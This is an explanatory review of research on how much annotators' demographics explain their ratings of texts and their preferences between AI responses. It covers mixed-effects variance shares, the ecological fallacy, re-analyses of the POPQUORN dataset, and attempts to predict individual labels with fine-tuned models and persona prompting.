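# How much demographics explain of people's text annotations and AI preferences

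## What it means for demographics to explain little variance

Annotation means attaching labels or ratings to data so that a computer model can learn from them. An annotator may read a comment from a web forum and rate its offensiveness from 1 to 5, or compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. Developers use ratings of texts to train classifiers that detect abuse or rudeness. They use choices between answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model to what people want. In RLHF, developers train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and then adjust the language model until its answers get higher scores.

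Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of AI responses. Annotators favoured opposite responses in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly. Dataset builders usually reduce such disagreements to one label by majority vote or averaging. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models then preferred one response about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. The source of the disagreement matters because the annotators who win the vote shape the model.

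Some of the variation in annotators' labels is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) separates mistakes, such as a misread instruction or a careless click, from "human label variation", which is legitimate disagreement between people who understood the task. Demographics, meaning group attributes such as age, gender, race and education rather than a person's attitudes, values and experiences, could plausibly explain some of this disagreement. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of labels from a sample resembling the US population, and concluded that annotators' backgrounds play a significant role in their judgments. Other researchers re-analysed the same ratings and concluded that demographics account for little of the variation. Much of the apparent conflict depends on what "account for" means.

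### Variance and its parts

Variance measures how widely ratings spread around their average. It is the mean of their squared distances from that average. Someone who knew nothing else about the ratings would do best to guess the average every time, and their mean squared error would equal the variance. The share of variance explained, written R², is the fraction of that error that disappears when the guesser also has some information about the annotators.

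A lot of the spread has nothing to do with annotators, since some comments are vile and others harmless. Researchers therefore use a mixed-effects regression, which in its simplest form is:

rating = overall level + effects of the annotator's attributes + baseline of the text + remainder

The effects of the attributes are average differences across the whole dataset, for instance between people over 60 and people in their thirties. The baseline is a random intercept: each text has a level of its own, and the regression estimates how widely those levels vary. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define two versions of R² for such models. Write A for the variance that comes from the attributes, T for the variance of the text baselines and E for the variance of the remainder. Then:

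marginal R² = A / (A + T + E)

conditional R² = (A + T) / (A + T + E)

With made-up values of 3, 42 and 55, marginal R² is 3% and conditional R² is 45%. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) fitted this regression to existing datasets of text ratings and found a marginal R² of about 10% at most.

Marginal R² depends on the texts as well as the people. Suppose the same annotators rated only comments of roughly equal offensiveness, so that T fell to nearly zero. The share explained by their attributes would rise from 3% to 3/58, or about 5%, even though the annotators hadn't changed. A small marginal R² from a dataset that ranges from pleasantries to slurs is therefore partly a result of that range.

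The remainder of 55 is harder to interpret because it mixes noise with individual differences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat annotation the way survey researchers treat a questionnaire, and split each label into several parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's strictness across all texts, the annotator's own settled reading of that particular text, and the effects of tiredness or distraction. A regression with a random intercept only for the texts leaves the last three parts together in the remainder. Researchers separate out strictness by adding a second random intercept, one for each annotator. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, explain that each person then starts from their own baseline, and the regression estimates the effects of age or race on top of that. Separating an annotator's own reading of a text from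 tiredness or distraction requires the same person to judge the same text at least twice.

By individual differences, the sceptics mean the stable part of the remainder, the differences between people that recur across their judgments. Its size is disputed. Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of the disagreements they sampled to matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, and interpreted them as personal taste. But they sorted the cases by reading the responses, which cannot show whether an annotator would make the same choice again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suspect that many would not. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Momentary noise also limits how accurate any predictor can be. If half the variance is noise, a perfect description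 of every annotator and every text would reach an R² of 50%, and a figure of 3% should be judged against that ceiling.

### Three questions and one example

The statement that demographics matter, or don't, may answer any of these questions:

- Do the averages of the groups differ?
- How much of the variance do the groups explain?
- Does knowing a person's group help to predict that person's judgment?

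The answers can be yes, very little and hardly, all from the same data. Take two groups of equal size whose ratings follow bell curves of the same width. Let their averages differ by d standard deviations, the standard deviation being the square root of the variance inside each group. Set that variance to 1. The group averages then lie d/2 above and d/2 below the overall average, so the groups contribute a variance of d²/4, and the total is 1 + d²/4. Dividing the first by the second gives

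R² = d² / (4 + d²)

which is the square of the conversion from d to a correlation that Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, give for equal groups. With d = 0.35, R² is about 3%.

For the question about single people there is a more intuitive measure, which Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. At d = 0.35 it is about 60%, where 50% would mean that the groups did not differ at all. Other values of d give the following:

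| Gap between group averages (d) | Variance explained (R²) | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores one of the lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 56% |
| 0.35 | 3.0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 13.8% | 71% |
| 1.03 | 21% | 77% |

The last row is the height gap between young men and women in the US survey data that Dick and colleagues use as an illustration. Men are clearly taller on average, yet sex explains only about a fifth of the variance in height. By comparison, explaining 3% of the variance is small, but not absurdly so. It is still of little use for prediction, because guessing each person's rating from the group average instead of the overall average cuts the typical error by 1.5%.

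Suppose we sample 500 people from each group and take one rating from each person. The difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error, or typical variation from sample to sample, of about 0.063 standard deviations. The gap of 0.35 is more than five times that. If the groups did not truly differ, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in ten million samples. Researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability, the p-value, falls below a threshold, usually 5%, so this gap is easily significant. The same gap would not be significant with 30 people in each group. With 50,000 in each group, even a gap of 0.02 would be significant, though it explains only a hundredth of one percent of the variance. Because significance depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study, a low p-value alone is evidence only that the averages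 differ.

The 3% also refers to single judgments. Suppose that, after subtracting the text baselines, group membership explains 3% of the variance in ratings, each annotator's general strictness explains 20%, and everything else explains 77%. If we average each annotator's ratings over 50 texts, the "everything else" mostly cancels, shrinking from 77 to about 1.5. Group membership then explains 3 parts in 24.5, or 12% of the variance between annotators' averages. Both percentages describe the same people, so a writer can make demographics look large or small by choosing which one to report.

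### What a large pool averages away

Group differences can matter more than individual ones when a reward model or classifier learns from many annotators. If each of the two groups in the example makes up half the population, and a company recruits 80% of its annotators from the higher-scoring one, the pool's average will be 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.1 standard deviations, above the population's. Individual differences also shift the average, by about 0.3 standard deviations with ten annotators but only 0.03 with a thousand. The error from the skewed recruitment stays at about 0.1 however many annotators the company recruits.

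When there are few annotators, their individual quirks dominate the results. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. One of the models, Claude 3 Haiku, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which annotator the researchers left out. The researchers would have needed more annotators, not more sentences, to fix this.

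The make-up of an annotator pool can shift a trained model even when most of the disagreement lies within groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, fine-tuned separate models on equal amounts of feedback from liberals and conservatives, from White and Black participants, and from women and men. The models differed by 3.4 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. Yet members of the same group agreed only weakly about toxicity, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a related finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned with human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. A skewed pool would produce that pattern, but so could the annotators'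 instructions.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how an individual behaves from the average behaviour of their group. The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare correlations between areas with correlations between people. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946 across the nine census divisions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 89% across divisions and 4% across individuals.

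For foreign birth, even the sign of the correlation changed. Divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619, or −0.526 by state), while individual immigrants were somewhat more likely than natives to be illiterate (+0.118). Robinson explained the difference arithmetically. An area's totals show how many immigrants and how many illiterate people live there, but not how many people are both, and the individual correlation depends on that overlap.

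His table also shows, more relevantly for annotators, that a group difference can be important even when R² is low. About 16% of Black Americans in it were illiterate, compared with under 3% of white Americans. This sixfold gap was the product of unequal schooling, and anyone planning schools would have wanted to know about it. Yet race explained only 4% of the variance in individual literacy, because most people in both groups could read.

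Selvin named the error a fallacy in 1958, according to a passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), on Andrew Gelman's blog. Robinson did not call it that. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to annotation in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They point out that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that this is not necessarily true of every white annotator. Knowing that it is unsafe to infer from a group to a person doesn't tell us how unsafe it is, and Robinson's readers often lacked the individual data to find out. Researchers who study annotators have that data, so they can measure how well a group average predicts one person's labels.

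### The sceptical argument

The case against explaining judgments by demographics has four premises:

1. Demographics explain a small share of the variance in single judgments.
2. Stable individual differences explain more.
3. Group membership therefore adds little to predicting a particular person's judgment.
4. The same holds for preferences between AI responses.

The inference in the third premise is strongest when a model has already seen some of a person's labels. The model can then learn that person's habits directly, and the attributes may add nothing. For someone whose labels it hasn't seen, a weak group average may be the best starting guess available. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe group attributes as possible base rates.

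## How much of the variation in labels demographics account for

For POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people in the US. The four tasks were rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite emails were, rewriting emails to sound more polite, and answering questions about a passage. Both rating tasks used a scale from 1 to 5. For offensiveness, 262 annotators gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 comments. For politeness, 506 annotators gave 25,042 ratings to 3,718 emails. Each of these annotators rated about 50 texts.

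Pei and Jurgens ran a regression on each set of ratings, with a random intercept for every text. The coefficients are gaps, in points on the five-point scale, between annotators who are alike on the other attributes:

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White rather than Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic rather than Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
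| Aged 25–29 rather than 18–25 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| Aged 60–64 rather than 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Woman rather than man | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| College degree rather than high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |

Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators. Even in the reading task, where most questions have a right answer, people with graduate degrees scored higher than people who had only finished high school. Pei and Jurgens concluded that background matters, so they advised dataset builders to recruit demographically balanced pools of annotators.

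Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the offensiveness scores that the comments already had in Ruddit, the source dataset. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, while Black and Asian annotators' averages reached only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that mostly White people had produced the Ruddit scores.

A simpler explanation is the number of ratings from each group. Comments had 8.7 ratings on average, so in a pool that mirrors the US population, about five would come from White annotators, one from a Black annotator and often none from an Asian annotator. An average of five ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, and noise lowers correlations. Pei and Jurgens report an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a correlation of 0.67 between the whole pool's averages and Ruddit. If we treat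 0.29 as the reliability of one rating, the standard formula for averaging (Spearman–Brown) implies that even if every group judged alike, averages of five ratings would correlate with Ruddit at about 0.62 and single ratings at about 0.41, which is close to the gap they found. This estimate is rough and doesn't bear on the regression coefficients. Comparing equal numbers of ratings from each group would be a better test.

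### Attributes, texts and the remainder

Hu and Collier asked how much of the variance such coefficients add up to. They fitted the same kind of regression to ten sets of annotations, including both of POPQUORN's. For offensiveness, marginal R² was 0.029 and conditional R² was 0.319. For politeness, the figures were 0.014 and 0.454. The texts' share is the difference between the two figures, so the ten sets divide as follows:

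| Judgment | Information about annotators | Attributes | Text | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of actions (volunteers, 87 countries) | demographics | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Toxicity (volunteers, 87 countries) | demographics | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
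| Social bias in posts | demographics | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets | demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets | demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Irony (five countries) | demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Acceptability of behaviour (mostly US) | demographics | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

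Hu and Collier state in their abstract that annotators' attributes explain under 10% of the variation in labels, but the figures in their table range from 0.5% to 10.6%. The highest figure includes annotators' opinions and habits as well as their demographics. Among the seven datasets with only demographic attributes, the median is 2.9%, the figure for offensiveness in POPQUORN.

If anything, POPQUORN's design raised the share of label variation that demographics explain. Pei and Jurgens suspected that annotators' backgrounds would matter most for borderline comments, so they deliberately picked more of those, and a narrower range of texts increases that share.

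Hu and Collier used the same approach to predict how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and the measured attributes explained 71.9% of the variance. An important reason for the higher share is that the vote regression included political attitudes and behaviour, which are much more closely related to a vote than age or race is to a rating of a Reddit comment. Hu and Collier also point to polarisation, which has made American voting more predictable. It matters less that everyone in the survey answered the same question, which kept differences between texts from diluting the result. Removing the variance due to text from the offensiveness ratings raises the share explained by demographics only from 2.9% to 4.1% (2.9 out of 71). The comparison is good evidence that this kind of regression can detect a large share where there is one, but not that demographics alone predict votes.

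### Fifty ratings from one person

The sceptical re-analysis of POPQUORN came in May 2026, when Maurer and colleagues repeated Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness regression and then added a random intercept for each annotator. Some of the results, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Comparison | Intercepts for texts only | Intercepts for texts and annotators | p-value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
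| Black rather than Asian | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic rather than Asian | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) | 0.16 |
| Aged 25–29 rather than over 65 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 rather than over 65 | +0.20 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.18) | 0.29 |

The coefficients barely moved, but the standard errors grew about 3.6 times, and every significant demographic effect disappeared.

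The original regression treated each rating as separate evidence. Suppose one of the roughly 30 Black annotators is unusually strict. All 50 of that person's ratings come out high, and the regression counts them as 50 signs that Black annotators are strict, although they all come from one person. With an intercept for each annotator, the regression attributes the pattern to the individual first. The evidence about race then depends mainly on the number of annotators (262), which is far smaller than the number of ratings (13,036).

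Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If each person gives m ratings, the variance of an estimated group difference is larger than it would be with independent ratings by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the leftover variance that comes from stable differences between people. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. We can run the formula backwards to estimate ρ. The standard errors in POPQUORN grew by 3.56, whose square is 12.7. With m = 50, ρ is 11.7/49, or about 0.24. Fifty ratings from one person were thus worth about as much as single ratings from four different people.

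Differences in how strict annotators are explain roughly a quarter of the variance left after accounting for the text, while demographics explain about 4%. These shares are about 16 and 2.9 percentage points of the total variance. Maurer and colleagues don't make this calculation, which is approximate and assumes that everyone rated exactly 50 comments. Still, strictness explains more than five times as much variance as demographics, which supports the sceptics' second premise, that stable individual differences explain more than demographics do.

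Even the 2.9 points may be too high. A regression with 16 demographic coefficients and about 250 people would probably explain about 6% of the differences between those people by chance alone, which is just over one point of the total variance.

The re-analysis makes Pei and Jurgens's estimates much less certain without changing them, but it does not show that the true effects are zero. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators now runs from about −0.13 to +0.50 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to half a point. With a standard error of 0.16, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 0.45 points, and most of the gaps that Pei and Jurgens reported are smaller.

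Maurer and colleagues did not re-run the politeness ratings, for which Pei and Jurgens had twice as many annotators as for offensiveness. If the standard errors for politeness also grew 3.56 times, the race and gender gaps would lose significance, but the gap between college and high school graduates and five of the nine age gaps would remain significant. Pei and Jurgens's conclusion may therefore hold up better for politeness than for offensiveness.

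*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of a different task. It analysed labels from about 650 people who had marked English or Spanish tweets as sexist or not. In a regression that ignored who had labelled what, every demographic coefficient was significant. When the regression included intercepts for tweets and annotators, gender and age were no longer significant, but Latino annotators, people with only a high school education and people living in Africa were still significantly less likely to call a tweet sexist.

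In the abstract of that paper, Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8% of the variance to demographics, but in the results section they attribute it to demographics and residual error together. Neither description fits the numbers, because the 8% is a fixed residual variance that doesn't measure demographics. Logistic regression, the usual kind for yes-or-no labels, sets this residual at π²/3, or about 3.29. The paper gives variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. With the residual included in the total, these three make up 92.3%, which is exactly the share that Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to the grouping of the data.

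Their study does show that an effect can look large but explain little of the variation. The odds that a Black annotator would call a given tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator. On the log-odds scale used for the variances above, that is a gap of 1.7, while the standard deviation is about 6.5.

### Noise or individuality

Strictness accounts for about 16 of the 68 points in POPQUORN's remainder. The other 52 combine differences in how individuals read particular comments with momentary noise, and researchers rarely collect the repeated ratings needed to tell the two apart. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that measured whether annotators gave an item the same label when they saw it again.

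They then ran their own small experiment, in which 16 American crowdworkers labelled 200 texts, 50 for each of four tasks, and labelled them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers chose the same label 66.7% of the time. For offensive language, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%.

People contradicted themselves on 25.6% of the offensive-language items and one another on 31.7%, so most of the disagreement between two people would also have arisen between two sessions with the same person. The 6.1-point gap suggests that stable differences between people, including their settled readings of particular texts, produced only about a fifth of the disagreement. That share could well be higher in other data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, where people are likely to waver,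 and some of the crowdworkers may not have been paying attention.

Some inconsistency also comes from learning rather than noise. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence in texts before and after a long period of annotation. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for others). According to the paper, perfect agreement would have meant that nobody's competence had improved.

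The remainder can be large even when annotators hardly differ in strictness. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) reports a regression on scores for the correctness of answers, in which the question accounted for about 34% of the variance, the annotator for 1.1% and the remainder for 65%. Equating that remainder with individuality would be a serious misreading of the data.

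The sceptics compare the demographic share with the whole remainder, which is 23 times as large in POPQUORN. But the part of that remainder we can attribute to individual annotators' strictness is only five or six times as large as the demographic share. Demographics make up about 15% of the general differences between annotators, which is modest but larger than 2.9%.

### When the effect of a group depends on the text

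Hu and Collier's regressions are linear and have no interactions, so they assume each attribute shifts ratings by the same amount for every text and every kind of person, which is why Hu and Collier call the result a weak baseline. For example, women might rate slurs against women half a point higher than men do and rate everything else the same. If 5% of comments contain such slurs, the average gap between women and men is 0.025 points, which a regression like Pei and Jurgens's would probably miss.

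Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets of harmful language, including POPQUORN. Their analysis included annotators' characteristics, linguistic features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words, and interactions between the two. Because this produced hundreds of possible effects, they used a statistical method that shrinks weak effects towards zero, and kept only the effects whose 90% interval excluded zero.

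No demographic attribute remained significant on its own in POPQUORN, but some interactions between demographics and the text did. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings, and men and women responded differently to comments that named particular people. In a second dataset, on hate speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A regression that averaged over politics would largely cancel out these age differences.

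In the third dataset, whose annotators came from several countries, women gave higher ratings to texts with slurs related to prostitution. This fits the idea that group membership matters more when the content concerns the annotator's own group. The effects of age and social status also differed for Egyptian annotators. Maurer and colleagues split this dataset's annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, so any single interaction may be unreliable. It is also unclear from Hu and Collier's figures whether country matters more than other attributes. Demographics explained 9.1% of the variance in irony labels from five countries, but at most 1.7% in the two sets of judgments from volunteers in 87 countries.

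Attitudes predicted labels better than demographics did. In the third dataset, the importance people placed on protecting others from harm was the only characteristic that predicted labels on its own in both halves of the data. In the fourth, a large collection of toxicity ratings by Kumar and colleagues, the strongest predictors were whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Answering these questions is close to rating the comment again, so the answers may predict the rating well without explaining why one person finds a comment toxic and another doesn't.

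Interactions can be important for the texts they concern and still add little to the overall share of variance explained. If ratings have a variance of about 1, the half-point gap in the imagined example would explain about 6% of the variance among comments with slurs against women, but only 0.3% across the whole dataset. Maurer and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the overall figure. They conclude that dataset builders should have many women of different backgrounds label the texts that contain such slurs, while uncontroversial texts may need no special pool of annotators.

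## Whether group membership predicts one person's labels

The regressions discussed so far describe ratings that researchers already had. A harder test is to predict a particular person's label when that label wasn't in the model's training data. In one respect, this is also a fairer test of demographics, because a neural network can learn the interactions that Hu and Collier's regressions leave out.

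Much of the evidence comes from one dataset. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the US to rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated about 20 of the 107,620 comments, and most comments received five ratings. Tuning existing toxicity classifiers to individual participants raised accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for tuning them to demographic groups.

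### Adding groups to a person's own labels

Orlikowski and colleagues took 111,780 of these ratings, from 5,002 annotators, and reduced each one to "toxic" or "non-toxic". They started from the design in *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021). A shared language model, RoBERTa, converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its content. A separate output layer for each annotator then uses those numbers to predict that person's label. The shared model learns from everyone's labels, but each output layer learns only from its own annotator's, about 17 on average.

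Orlikowski and colleagues then inserted group layers between the two parts. In the gender version, predictions for all women pass through one layer and predictions for all men through another before reaching the individual layers. They built similar versions for age, education and sexual orientation.

Extra layers can change a model's performance even if the groups mean nothing. As a control, the researchers therefore shuffled people among the groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same. They scored the models by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels and on which 100 is perfect:

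| Annotators | Individual layers only | Gender layers added | Shuffled gender layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

Gender-specific layers did no better than layers for random groups, and none of the other attributes produced a significant gain. Scores varied between runs by about half a point for men and up to 1.2 points for women, so the experiment could have missed a very small benefit.

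All three models learned from the person's own labels, so the experiment measures only what group membership adds to those labels. It can't show that group membership is useless on its own, because no model had group layers without individual ones. There was also no text-only model, so we can't tell from these scores how much the individual layers helped.

The choice of attributes matters too. Orlikowski and colleagues tested attributes one at a time and did not include race or political views. They also expected group layers to help more on comments about the groups in question than on a broad mix of toxic comments.

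### New texts and new annotators

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) filled several of these gaps. It was written by researchers from the 2023 experiment together with Pei and Jurgens, and it combined 147,297 annotations from five tasks. These were POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, two tasks on the intimacy and the sentiment of tweets, and DICES, in which more than 100 people judged whether each of 350 chatbot conversations was safe.

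The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the label each annotator gave. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both.

They divided the data in two ways. In the split by text, the model trained on some texts and predicted labels for others, with the same people in both parts. Here the attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, and IDs improved them much more. Adding attributes to IDs made no substantial difference, which repeats the 2023 result with a larger model and several attributes at once.

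An annotator's ID doesn't describe the person, but it links that person's labels to one another. In the offensiveness data, each ID appeared with about 35 ratings during training, so the model could learn from those ratings alone that annotator 72 is strict, or doesn't mind swearing. IDs also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one on texts that divided annotators.

In the split by annotator, the people in the test set did not appear in the training data. Neither IDs nor attributes improved predictions much over the text alone. This was inevitable for IDs, because the model had no labels for the new ones. But this is where attributes should have helped most, because the model could have used what it had learned about how older people rate offensive comments as a first guess for an older person it had no labels from.

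Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues suspected that attributes helped in the split by text because they worked as IDs for individual annotators. Two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education already make 144 possible profiles, and the offensiveness data had only 262 annotators. Only one of them was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so that profile identified him as an ID would. Other profiles were shared by many annotators, such as the 17 White women in their fifties with college degrees.

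The researchers compared annotators who had unique profiles with those who had the most common ones. Including attributes improved predictions considerably for the first group but not consistently for the second. If the model had learned how groups rate texts, it should have done well on the common profiles, for which it had the most examples. The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had more formative experiences, but this wouldn't explain why attributes didn't consistently help with common profiles.

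The result supports the sceptics' third premise, that group membership adds little to predicting a particular person's judgment, but it is weaker evidence that there are no group differences to learn. In the split by annotator, the offensiveness model trained on 183 people, of whom only about 20 would have been Black, a small sample from which to learn how Black Americans rate comments. The scoring was also coarse. A gap of 0.2 points between groups, like those in POPQUORN, would shift the average of a large pool but will seldom change which of five labels is the most likely.

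### Two studies in which demographics helped

Two earlier studies used the Kumar dataset and reached more favourable conclusions about demographics. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets developers choose whose opinions a classifier should reflect. If a developer asks for a jury of six women and six men, for example, the system predicts how individual annotators who fit that description would rate a comment. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) wanted to predict whether members of a group would be offended by a comment about that group.

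Both teams measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, so lower numbers are better:

| Information given to the model | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text and IDs | not tested | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and IDs | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |

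The text-only models in both studies learned to predict a comment's average rating, so they made the same prediction for everyone. Adding demographics to this baseline lowered the error by about 0.09. Orlikowski and colleagues used a more demanding baseline in 2023, a model that already had a layer for each person. The results are compatible because demographics can improve predictions when a model has no other information about an annotator, yet add nothing when it has already learned from that annotator's past labels.

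Gordon and colleagues' results even support the sceptics' view of individual differences. Adding IDs to demographics reduced the error by a further 0.20, about twice as much as demographics had. But they didn't test IDs alone, so we can't tell whether demographics would still have helped once IDs were included. Both teams also counted political views and the importance of religion as demographics, which gave demographics a better chance of predicting labels than age, gender, race and education alone would have had.

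In contrast, Fleisig and colleagues found that annotator IDs made their predictions worse, probably because of the format. They inserted each ID into the text, and they suggest that their language model made poor use of IDs because they have no meaning in ordinary language. Gordon and colleagues instead gave each annotator a separate set of learned numbers and got much better predictions from the same dataset.

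The data Fleisig and colleagues used did not identify annotators, so they made IDs by assigning a number to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets matched more than one person, so a full description in words usually identified one person too. Because the researchers split the data by comment, the same annotators could appear in training and testing. Some of the improvement to 0.69 may therefore have come from the descriptions being used as IDs, as in *Beyond Demographics*.

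That can't be the whole explanation. A model given only race, social media use and the annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, as good as with the full set of demographics. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of answers, so the model must have learned something that holds for more than one person. But two of the three inputs describe habits and opinions. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, the same as the text-only model, and gender, education or political leaning alone did worse, at about 1.0.

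### Describing a person to a language model

In persona prompting, researchers describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would, so they don't need annotators' labels to train it. Hu and Collier tried this on 600 ratings from each of four datasets. They asked six large models to predict each rating twice, with and without a description of the annotator, and calculated how much of the variance in the human ratings the models' answers explained.

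On average, the descriptions changed R² by +0.06 for the toxicity of tweets, −0.01 for the Kumar comments, +0.01 for irony and −0.02 for the politeness of POPQUORN's emails. The only sizeable gain, for toxicity, came largely from Llama 2 70B, whose R² rose from 0.17 to 0.40. Annotators' attributes explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of this jump can't have come from knowledge about the annotators. The longer prompt probably helped the model do the task at all. The other five models got slightly worse on average.

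Hu and Collier nevertheless report modest, statistically significant improvements, and the average distance between predicted and actual ratings did fall in all three datasets with rating scales, by as much as 0.22 points for the Kumar comments. This distance shrinks when a model stops rating everything too harshly, even if it is no better at telling one annotator from another. Such general shifts don't affect R², which hardly changed, so the personas seem to have corrected the models' overall rating level more than they captured individual differences.

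#### The election survey

Hu and Collier also tested whether persona prompting works better when personal attributes matter more. They took 21 questions from a 2012 survey of American voters, such as how much the president was to blame for the economy, and simulated the answers of 600 respondents. For each question, they compared the R² of the models' predictions with the R² of a regression fitted to the respondents' real answers.

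One of the best models, Tulu 2 DPO 70B, achieved 81% of the regression's R². The regression explained 61% of the variance in people's answers to the question about blaming the president, so 81% of that would be about 49% of the variance. That is impressive for a model that had seen none of the answers, and it shows that persona prompting can work when the description is informative.

But where the regression's R² was below 0.1, the models' R² often fell to zero. Nearly all the text ratings Hu and Collier analysed are in that range, so applying the 81% to them would be a mistake.

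#### Newer models

All the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Later studies found that newer models respond to demographic descriptions, but seldom in a way that better matches real annotators. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, gave GPT-4o and Claude descriptions of POPQUORN's annotators. GPT-4o's ratings changed by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. Irrelevant details, such as a zodiac sign or a house number, sometimes changed the ratings even more, but without a pattern. Schäfer and colleagues interpret the demographic changes as systematic, but did not test whether they brought the ratings closer to those of the people described.

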